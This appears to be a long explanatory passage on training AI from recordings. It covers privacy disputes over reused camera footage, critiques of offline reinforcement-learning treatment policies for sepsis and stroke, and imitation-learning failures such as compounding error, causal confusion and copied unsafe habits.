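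In March 2014, researchers at Duke University used eight cameras to record about 2,000 people, mostly students, walking across the campus between classes. They later put the footage on a public website to help others develop software that follows people from one camera to the next. According to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the university's ethics board had instead approved a study in a defined indoor space, with data available only on request.

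Carlo Tomasi, the computer scientist who supervised the work, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the newspaper. He wrote that the researchers had studied how objects move and had no interest in anyone's identity. Posters at every entrance to the area had explained the research and how people could have their data erased, but nobody had asked for erasure.

Other researchers used the footage for re-identification, which matches pictures of the same person from different cameras. The users included companies that had supplied Chinese police with facial recognition software, and two Chinese military academies. It is debatable whether this went beyond the dataset's purpose. Harvey (2021), whose investigation *Duke MTMC Dataset* led to the dataset's withdrawal, points out that such work fits the dataset's stated aim of improving tracking across cameras. But the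 people filmed had only walked past a poster, which they may not have noticed.

Duke closed the website in April 2019, but existing copies of the data remained. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 later papers that used the data. At least 116 of them relied on datasets that other researchers had derived from the original and that its creators did not control.

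The other case involves private homes. Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbells and security cameras, and many customers put the cameras in bedrooms and nurseries. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Ring in 2023. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that until September 2017, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine had access to every customer's videos. Staff reviewed the videos partly to label people and objects for training algorithms. One employee spent months watching thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. Ring's terms mentioned product improvement in the middle of dense legal text, but did not tell customers that staff could watch all their recordings.

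Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), it had to delete:

- within 30 days, all recordings from before March 2018 that employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development
- within 90 days, all face embeddings, which are lists of numbers derived from pictures of faces, collected before March 2018
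- within 90 days, any model or algorithm developed even partly from reviewing and annotating those recordings

If deleting a model was technically infeasible, Ring's chief executive could instead explain why in a sworn statement. Ring also agreed to pay $5.8 million, and the FTC (2024) later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds.

Deleting the models matters more than the money, because otherwise a company could erase the videos and keep what it had learned from them. The order also bars staff from reviewing customers' videos except for a few purposes, such as investigating crime, unless a user has given express consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count. This rule is about people watching videos, so it is less clear that it would restrict a system that learns from footage nobody has watched. ViBe's appearance network and the latent action models both learn without human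 labels.

### Does the demand for training data lead to more recording?

If footage is valuable as training data, camera owners have a reason to record more than they need for security and to keep it longer. The incentive is stronger for rare events. About 14 hours of video gave ViBe enough examples of ordinary driving, but a developer who wanted real crashes at the same roundabout might need years of footage.

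The most direct evidence about storage comes from voice recordings. In a companion to its case against Ring, the FTC alleged that Amazon permanently kept children's conversations with its Alexa assistant and undermined parents' right to delete them. Amazon could then use the recordings to improve its language processing.

Camera companies are also claiming broader rights over footage. GeekRadar's *myQ's new terms widen what Chamberlain can do with camera footage* (2026) reports that Chamberlain, which makes myQ home cameras, has published terms dated January 2027 that explicitly allow it to train AI on customers' content. Chamberlain told reporters that customers can volunteer their data and opt out at any time, but an earlier notice from the company indicates that it keeps its rights over footage it already has. It hasn't disclosed which clips it trains on, and the terms don't show how it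 actually uses footage.

Flock, a surveillance company with cameras in thousands of US communities, employs workers in the Philippines to review and classify footage, according to *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* (Cox, 2025). Police and residents wanted these recordings anyway, and the report doesn't show that Flock records more because of this new use.

There is some evidence of extra recording, mostly from worn cameras. The factory workers in Karur film their hands only because robot developers can use the video. One of them, Shoba Kirubakaran, told NPR that this was the third time she had worn a camera and that nobody had explained why. Crew Robotics' *Physical AI data collection platform* encourages warehouses, hotels and security firms to record their work now, on the grounds that the data will become an asset. In some cases it offers payment by volume.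 This is a sales pitch, so it is better evidence of what vendors hope for than of what their customers do.

However, buyers seem to want footage that security cameras can't provide. Davis (2025) found robotics companies offering $10 to $150 an hour for first-person video of activities such as cooking and laundry. According to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), Memories.ai, a startup whose customers include three leading AI laboratories, hires gig workers to film themselves. Vision Lab, which sells first-person video from factories, says industrial data "cannot be scraped or passively collected". The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is consistent with the difficulty of seeing workers' hands from a ceiling camera.

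Old footage would not save buyers much money either. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* estimates that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training a robot. On those figures, free warehouse recordings would cut a buyer's costs by only 13–17%, even if they were as easy to prepare as purpose-made video. To limit storage and processing costs, Lumana's software filters footage on site before sending anything to the cloud.

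The evidence that companies reuse footage to train AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that owners of fixed cameras record more or store footage longer for that purpose. That could change if models get better at extracting actions from poor views, because footage that is nearly worthless today would then be worth keeping.

The law provides some deterrent. The FTC warns companies that misuse personal data that they may well have to delete the products they built with it, as Ring did. But this threat applies to data that a company obtained or used unlawfully, so it gives the company little reason to record less if customers have validly agreed to the training.

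## Can treatment policies learned from medical records be trusted?

Hospital records usually include what the clinician did and what happened to the patient afterwards, both of which security footage lacks. Developers can therefore look for the treatments that led to the best outcomes instead of only imitating clinicians. Researchers have published many treatment policies learned this way, especially for intensive care. But most of the claimed benefits are estimates from old records, which often leave out the doctors' reasons for their decisions.

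### From patient chart to learning problem

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which a severe infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs run short of oxygen. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, in more severe cases, vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Guidelines offer only general advice on how much to give and when to start.

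To learn from these decisions, developers divide each hospital stay into time steps. The patient's measurements at each step are the state, and the doses are the action. Developers choose the reward themselves instead of inferring a goal from the doctor's behaviour. They usually give it at the end of the stay, with points for survival and a penalty for death. All three are approximations. Zhao points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) that a recorded action may be an order rather than a dose the patient received, and that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage doctors to discharge patients too early.

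Behavioural cloning would turn these records into a policy that predicts what doctors will do. Offline reinforcement learning tries to work out what they should do, using only stored data and a stated reward. A common approach estimates the value of each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved to state s′ after receiving a in state s, and the sum covers every possible next state. The final outcomes have fixed values, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the method works backwards from them.

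Suppose 100 patients in the same state received a high dose. If 60 of them moved to a state worth 80 and 40 to a state worth 20, the high dose is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. If the low dose is worth 62, the policy recommends the low dose, even if doctors chose the high one nine times out of ten. A cloned policy would usually choose the high dose, as the doctors did.

Cloning only the treatment of patients who survived can still copy poor decisions and miss good ones. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Smart Imitator* that both kinds of decision can occur in a case, whether or not it is successful.

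### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The team developed it with records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

They summarised each patient with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, at four-hour intervals for up to 72 hours. They then grouped similar measurements into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor gave 25 dose combinations. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission. The team built 500 versions of the model and kept the one whose estimated performance had the highest lower confidence limit.

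The team estimated that, on the scale from −100 to +100, the AI Clinician's policy was worth 84.5 in the test hospitals and the doctors' policy 56.9. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Doctors gave patients vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician's policy would have given them 30% of the time. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. In Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

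The estimated benefit is surprisingly large. A survival scores 200 points more than a death, so a gain of 27.6 points corresponds to about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring any discounting of later rewards. Only about 16 in 100 patients in the test hospitals died in hospital, so the estimate implies that better dosing would have prevented most of the deaths. Yet the team noted that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for more than a decade.

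The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the policy's is also weak evidence. Doctors may depart from the usual doses because a patient is not responding to them, so a mismatch can indicate a difficult case. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a policy that recommends herbal prescriptions, but acknowledges that patients whose care matched the model may have been better managed in other ways.

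### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

No doctor had treated these patients on the AI Clinician's advice, so the team relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data produced by people who acted differently. They used importance weighting, which counts a patient more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to choose the treatment the patient received. Each patient's weight is

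w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ)

where the product runs over all the time steps. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and the bottom is the probability that the doctors would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes, Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If doctors gave a drug to 25% of patients in some clinical state and the new policy would give it to 50%, each patient who received it counts twice. This weighting works well for a single decision when there are plenty of records, but over a series of decisions the weights multiply. A weight of 2 at each of ten steps gives a patient a total weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The total would reach 262,144 over the 18 steps in the AI Clinician's 72 hours of data.

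In a hypothetical study of 1,001 patients, one patient has a statistical weight of 1,024 and the other 1,000 each have a weight of 1. Of those 1,000, 80% survived. The estimated survival rate is 1,824/2,024, or 90%, if the heavily weighted patient also survived, and 800/2,024, or 40%, if that patient died. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 4, which means the study is about as informative as one with four equally weighted patients.

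The probabilities at the bottom of the fraction are also estimates, because nobody recorded how likely a doctor was to choose each dose. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), for instance, estimates them with a behavioural-cloning model, which is trained to imitate the clinicians' choices.

A patient's importance weight can also fall to zero. Jeter and colleagues, in criticising the AI Clinician, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that evaluating such a policy with importance weighting discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score could not come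 from this bias, because its policy recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

The reply explains the odd result but also confirms that the method can make a dangerous policy look good. The AI Clinician tends to recommend vasopressors, which rules out the most extreme form of the bias but not milder forms.

Komorowski and colleagues answered some other criticisms more convincingly. The critics had tried to reproduce the work with a different model and only 5,366 patients. All of these patients had received both fluids and vasopressors, which left out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. But Komorowski's team agreed that four-hour steps were coarse and that off-policy evaluation remained very difficult.

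The team had also tried to stop the AI Clinician from recommending treatments that doctors almost never used. But in 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. If doctors choose a treatment 5% of the time and a policy always chooses it, the ratio for that step is 20, and two such steps give a weight of 400.

The records may contain almost no evidence to reweight for treatments that doctors rarely or never gave. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that researchers built from hospital records to compare treatment policies. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these appeared in the records more than 20 times, so the researchers had to invent what happens after the other 87%.

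| Assumption about rarely used treatments | Survival under the doctors' policy | Survival under random treatment |
|---|---|---|
| They work as well as the average common treatment | 78% | 78% |
| They always kill the patient | 42% | 1% |

Neither assumption is realistic, but researchers cannot tell from the records where the truth lies between them. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting a range for each policy instead of a single score. When they allowed for the possibility that rarely used treatments work better than common ones, they could not show that any of the 19 policies in one set did better than choosing treatments at random.

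Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a model to predict the total reward that would follow each action if the new policy made all later decisions. Because FQE doesn't multiply ratios, its estimates are more stable, but they can be wrong if the model is wrong. Zhao recommends comparing several methods, but warns that they may agree only because they share mistaken assumptions.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

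Methods that learn treatment policies from medical records generally assume that the records contain every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A missing factor can create a false link between the two, called confounding. For example, if doctors save a drug for their sickest patients and the records don't fully capture how sick those patients were, the drug can appear to cause deaths.

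In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half have severe disease and half have mild disease. Doctors treat most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. But if the records leave out severity, only the bottom row is visible, and the treatment seems to cause 15 extra deaths per 100 patients.

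Importance weighting can correct this if the records include severity. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, we give each treated severe patient a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, because doctors treated 80% of severe patients. Each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted number of deaths is 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 45 out of 200 patients, a death rate of 22.5%. The same calculation for treating nobody gives 30%.

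If severity is left out, the doctors seem to treat half of all patients at random, so every patient gets a weight of 2. The estimates become 33% for treating everyone and 18% for treating nobody, so a learning system would choose to treat nobody. Adding a million similar patients would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

Intensive-care databases record many signs of severity, but not the doctor's overall impression of a patient. Policies learned from records assume there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review.

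### Earlier vasopressin in septic shock

The OVISS study, published in 2025, applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision than the AI Clinician's. Patients with septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin. OVISS used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to add it.

The learned policy recommended starting vasopressin earlier than doctors usually did, when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine and had less organ failure. The study estimated that following the policy would reduce the odds of death in hospital by 19% (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The team tested the policy on three other datasets and tried several variations of the reward.

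Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise these checks but find several reasons for caution:

- The model described each patient with only 14 current measurements. It did not include antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, all of which can affect survival.
- The reward was −20 for a death and +1 for some favourable changes, such as a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Enough small rewards could outweigh a death.
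- The study compared its policy with simple rules that started vasopressin late, such as 12 hours after the onset of shock. A six-hour rule would have been a fairer test.

OVISS also reported an E-value of 1.46. An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. A factor that made patients 46% more likely to receive vasopressin and was linked to a 46% difference in the risk of death could account for the OVISS finding. Severity has a much stronger effect in the worked example above, where severe patients are four times as likely to receive treatment and, without it, five times as likely to die.

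Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of a 5% lower risk of death, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. Those trials don't settle whether the learned timing helps, because they tested the drugs rather than that timing, and some subgroup analyses suggest that timing matters.

Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST Physician that OVISS shows patients do better when they receive vasopressin earlier, as guidelines already recommend, not that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Her interpretation holds only if the study dealt adequately with confounding. But researchers could test a simple rule like "start earlier" in a randomised trial without using a learned policy.

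### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) looked for false benefits from learned treatment policies. The study used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients in South Korea, and its main analysis covered 44,894 people admitted after 2018. The policies chose among six drug strategies for preventing blood clots, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin.

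The effective sample size for importance weighting was only 0.21%, as if every 1,000 patients provided the information of about two, so Rhee used FQE. The reward depended mainly on patients' disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6. Each point changed the reward by about 0.167, and Rhee treated one point as the smallest change that would matter to patients.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
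|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Both parts adjusted for the patient's initial condition | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

The middle result was highly significant, and its E-value of 18.37 suggested that no plausible unrecorded factor could explain it. But disability after a stroke depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, then rewarded the policy only for outcomes better than predicted. Most of the gain disappeared. With disability after one year as the outcome, it fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

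Subtracting a prediction that doesn't depend on treatment should not change the true difference between two policies, because it takes the same amount from both. The large change in the estimate therefore suggests that the evaluation did not properly separate severity from the effects of treatment. However, the comparison is imperfect because the adjusted reward also left out separate terms for death and good recovery, and Rhee estimates that the adjustment may have removed up to 27% of any real benefit.

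The study also had little scope to find a benefit. The hospitals followed guidelines closely, and 98% of the recorded patient features stayed the same between the two decisions, so there was little sequential information to learn from. The study shows that a significant result and a high E-value aren't enough to establish a benefit, but it doesn't rule out useful policies for other treatments.

### Copying the care of dying patients

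Some patients in intensive-care records receive less treatment because their doctors have stopped trying to prolong life. In the studies that Ren and Liao cite in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), the share of intensive-care deaths that follow such a withdrawal of treatment ranges from 0% to 84%. The database they used, MIMIC-III, has no labels that separate these decisions from ordinary dose reductions. A policy trained on it may therefore learn to reduce a dying patient's drugs, which Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry.

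One model, MedDT, learns to predict doctors' doses from a patient's measurements, previous doses and outcome. Another, HCT-RL, is not given previous doses, puts less weight on the most common actions and is trained to be cautious about actions missing from the data. By the usual standards, MedDT was better. Its prediction error was about one-eighth as large, and its FQE score was slightly higher, 65.3 against 63.4.

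Ren and Liao then took real patient records and changed only the level of lactate, which tends to rise in the blood as shock gets worse. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate is high. As they raised the lactate level, HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10%, but MedDT reduced treatment by about 15%, then reversed part of that reduction at extreme levels.

Another test compared MedDT's recommendations when blood pressure fell alone and when it fell while heart rate and lactate rose. The combination is more dangerous and should lead to more vasopressor. On records from a newer database, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for the combination than for low blood pressure alone.

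The team designed HCT-RL to avoid this problem. Some of the altered records may describe patients who could not exist, since lactate rarely changes by itself. The link to end-of-life care is an inference, because the database has no labels to confirm it. Still, a model that gives less support as a patient gets sicker is unsafe whatever the cause, and neither standard score revealed the problem.

### From intensive care to the emergency department

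A policy can also fail when it is used where doctors collect different information. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a study of whether the AI Clinician could work in an emergency department. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. The survey also lists late diagnosis of sepsis and large differences in treatment as obstacles.

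The AI Clinician needs 48 variables to assign a patient to one of its 750 states. When most of them are missing, software has to fill the gaps with estimates. Zhao notes that this can erase useful information, because a missing test may mean the doctor wasn't worried enough to order it. The policy also has the least data early on, when doctors still don't know whether the patient has sepsis.

### Staying close to what doctors do

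Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that many of the failures come from using the data to evaluate policies that differ too much from what doctors did. A policy that mostly agrees with doctors is easier to evaluate, because the ratio in the importance weight is 1 wherever the two choose treatments with the same probabilities. A policy that differs at only one step out of ten therefore cannot produce weights like 1,024.

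In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen. Their learned policy decided each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. They prevented the policy from choosing treatments that doctors rarely used, and made it defer to the doctor wherever the choice seemed to make little difference.

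The final policy had 60 patient states. It left the decision to doctors in 36, recommended their usual choice in 22 and recommended a clearly different one in only two. Among hospital stays that included either of those two states, the team estimated that the policy would lower the death rate from 3.8% to 2.2%. The estimate was based on patients admitted in 2019, after the training period, but at the same hospital.

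This claim is much more cautious than the AI Clinician's, and a trial could focus on the two disputed states. But keeping to common treatments doesn't remove confounding. In the worked example, doctors chose each option often, and the estimates were still wrong when severity was missing from the data.

Expert knowledge can provide another check. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project on the AI Clinician that defined five situations in which a decision would probably be unsafe. The team compared how often the system and human doctors broke rules written by intensive-care experts, then changed the reward to make the system safer. Such rules can catch dangers that experts foresee, but they can't show that the remaining recommendations save lives.

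Clinicians can also review the recommendations directly. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a model trained to recommend insulin doses. Blood sugar responds to insulin within hours, so this effect appears in the records much sooner than any effect on survival.

Two endocrinologists chose hourly doses for 20 patients using the full record, including what happened later. GLUCOSE used only the information available at each moment. For ten patients from the database used to develop it, its doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for the doctors who had treated the patients. For ten from another database, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24. Two other specialists, who did not know which doses came from the model, rated its doses at least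 as highly as those of senior clinicians for safety and effectiveness, but nobody gave the model's doses to a patient.

Having a doctor approve each recommendation helps only if the doctor notices the bad ones. Zhao warns that clinicians may trust a system too readily or stop paying attention after too many alerts. A proper test has to cover the doctor and the system working together.

### Tests with doctors and patients

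Zhao describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Most studies of treatments such as sepsis drugs use old records. Studies of health apps more often randomise people to different messages or suggestions, but they tend to measure short-term behaviour rather than lasting health.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026) describes a randomised experiment that tested how advice from an existing AI system affected clinicians' decisions in complex sepsis cases. The system had learned from the records of 21,065 patients. The experiment measured the quality of the decisions, so it cannot show whether the advice would help patients survive.

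The team also used past records to estimate where the system's advice was better than the original treatment. Overall, the system scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians. In cases where the viable treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower than they did, though that difference could easily be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that the system performed worse in these cases than in the rest, by 4.83 points. Doctors are most likely to want advice in such cases, but the estimates suggest the system is least likely to improve on their decisions there.

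The AI Clinician has moved slowly towards clinical use. Komorowski and colleagues said in 2019 that it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly. Imperial College then planned a "shadow mode" study called XP1, in which the system would process data from current patients without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The registration for the next study describes XP1 as a safety check with off-duty clinicians, but gives no results.

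That next study, XP2, would run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units in London. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registration that carries a 2026 date, still lists the study as "not yet enrolling", with a target of 64 participants. XP2 would exclude patients whose doctors have decided against full treatment, which would remove some of the cases that can lead to toxic mimicry. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, doctors would say whether each suggested dose seemed right, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically.

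XP2 has no comparison group and would mainly assess whether the system is practical to use. Its investigators describe it as preparation for a large randomised trial across several hospitals, which would test whether the recommendations improve patients' outcomes.

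## What unsafe behaviour can agents pick up from recordings?

An agent can become unsafe by copying people inaccurately, such as by making small mistakes or reacting to the wrong cue. It can also become unsafe by copying them accurately. An agent may learn to skip a safety check because the clerks in its recordings skip it, and a sepsis model may learn to cut a patient's drugs because doctors did so for patients who were dying.

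### Small errors in long tasks

The cloned cars on the simulated Dutch roundabout strayed from plausible paths because of compounding error. Each small mistake put a car in a situation that no recording covered, where it was more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad it can get. Suppose that a clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, measured in the situations the demonstrator reached, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

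J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where T is the number of steps, J(π) is the clone's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100. A hundred steps cannot cost more than that, so the bound doesn't even rule out failing at every step. A less extreme clone, with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and no ability to recover, would average about 37 bad steps out of 100.

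In their remedy, DAgger, the agent attempts the task, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and retrain. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTε at most, where ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the same task has an extra cost of about 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If a mistake is impossible to undo, such as paying the wrong supplier, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

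DAgger is rarely an option with passive data, because the clerk in a three-year-old log isn't there to answer questions.

Cloning alone can do better than the quadratic bound under some conditions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the −log π penalty that developers commonly use. They proved that the agent's shortfall relative to the demonstrator grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and a single network that can represent this behaviour handles every step. But people at work don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and the quadratic growth can return when they don't. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), without further assumptions it can occur in the worst case even if the demonstrator answers the agent's questions.

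The problem is harder for robots than for agents that press keys, because a robot's arm can be slightly out of position. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the errors of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. Predicting several actions at a time and training on more varied demonstrations both help.

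Errors still compound in current agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In tasks at a computer terminal, the agents got 5.3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. Of all the runs that contained a clear first mistake, 69.5% failed. The models were trained by other methods as well as imitation, so the figures don't show how much of the problem comes from imitation.

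The mistakes are also easy to miss. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied workflows of more than 60 steps across several applications and found that mistakes spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and that 60% surfaced only at the last step. For example, an agent that opened the wrong supplier's record might see no error message until it had sent the payment.

Developers usually train screen agents on successful runs, which is part of the trouble. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) points out that such agents get little guidance on what to do once they have gone off track.

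### Braking because the brake light is on

A clone can also predict a person's actions accurately for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings from this car can predict most of the braking from the light alone. On the road, the light comes on only if the agent brakes, so an agent that brakes only when the light is on will never start braking. A network trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better.

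An agent trained on screen recordings can mistake an effect of a person's actions for a cue to act. Many buttons in office software change colour when the cursor is over them, so a recording shows the change just before almost every click on them. An agent that had learned to click whenever a button changed colour would not have learned when to move the cursor to the button.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by showing agents their own previous action, for instance as a small number on the screen in Pong. With the number, the agent predicted held-out recordings better but scored lower when it played. They also cite another team's comparison of two networks in simulated driving, only one of which received the car's recent path.

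| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who looked only at prediction error would choose the policy that drives worse. To fix this, de Haan and colleagues propose training policies that rely on different inputs, then either trying them out or asking the demonstrator about situations where the policies disagree, but a developer who has only stored recordings can do neither.

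*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis and attributes the problem to feedback. An agent's past actions affect what it sees next, so a moment of braking leads to more braking. On this view, developers should measure the resulting shift in what the agent sees and correct for it directly.

Larger models seem less prone to the problem. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of people playing video games. In a toy version of the brake-light problem, a linear policy could have solved the task, but training found the solution only with deeper, non-linear networks. In the full-sized models, reliance on real causes increased with model size and the amount of data. This is encouraging for systems like FDM-1, which also receive their own earlier actions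 as input.

However, more data cannot fix every case. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, studied small networks that learn to correct a robot's main model from an operator's interventions. If the main model proposes a movement of 5 millimetres and the operator makes one of 8, the small network should learn to add 3. But if the network receives the proposed movement as an input, it can subtract the 5 and learn the operator's full movement of 8 instead, which discards everything the main model has learned. Guo and colleagues proved that learning the correction is then the same problem as learning the operator's movement from scratch, however much data there is.

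They addressed this by hiding the main model's proposal from the small network. With two hours of human corrections, the full method raised a real robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. They still consider causal confusion an ongoing risk, because no fix for one form of it has been shown to work on another.

Robots that follow written instructions often rely on the background or the camera angle instead of the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a training method that often eliminates such shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.1% average success on LIBERO-Plus, a test of robustness to changes in the scene. That was 11.4 points above the best alternative. Guo and colleagues got 99.6% on selected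 tasks from that benchmark with the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra by changing only its prompt, so the strongest models may avoid many of these errors.

Knowing what the demonstrator was looking at also helps. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded people's eye movements and trained agents to attend to the same parts of the picture. In Atari games, its improvement over ordinary cloning was 179% larger than that of rival methods. But few recordings of ordinary work include eye movements.

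### Learning people's bad habits

A perfect clone would still copy people's unsafe habits. If clerks skip the manager's approval for large corrections 30% of the time, the best possible clone does too, because the −log π penalty is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the clerks' behaviour. Developers could remove this habit by making the agent always take the most probable action, but if clerks skipped approval 60% of the time, this would make the agent skip it every time.

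Logs don't mark unsafe habits as unsafe. A shared password appears as keystrokes followed by a successful login, like any other password, and an agent that memorised it could type it again. A skipped check leaves no entry, but an entry may also be missing because a manager approved a correction by phone.

Yue and colleagues give a harmless example of how a demonstrator's style affects a clone. In one of their games, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Many of the recorded players pressed them while turning round, so the presses were hard to distinguish from the movement. The model pressed all three in only about 20% of trials, but in about 80% when instructed to press the red buttons. An instruction can therefore make a model more likely to perform a step that the recordings obscure. For the invoice agent, somebody would have to write such an instruction for every check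 that matters, and the agent still might not always follow it.

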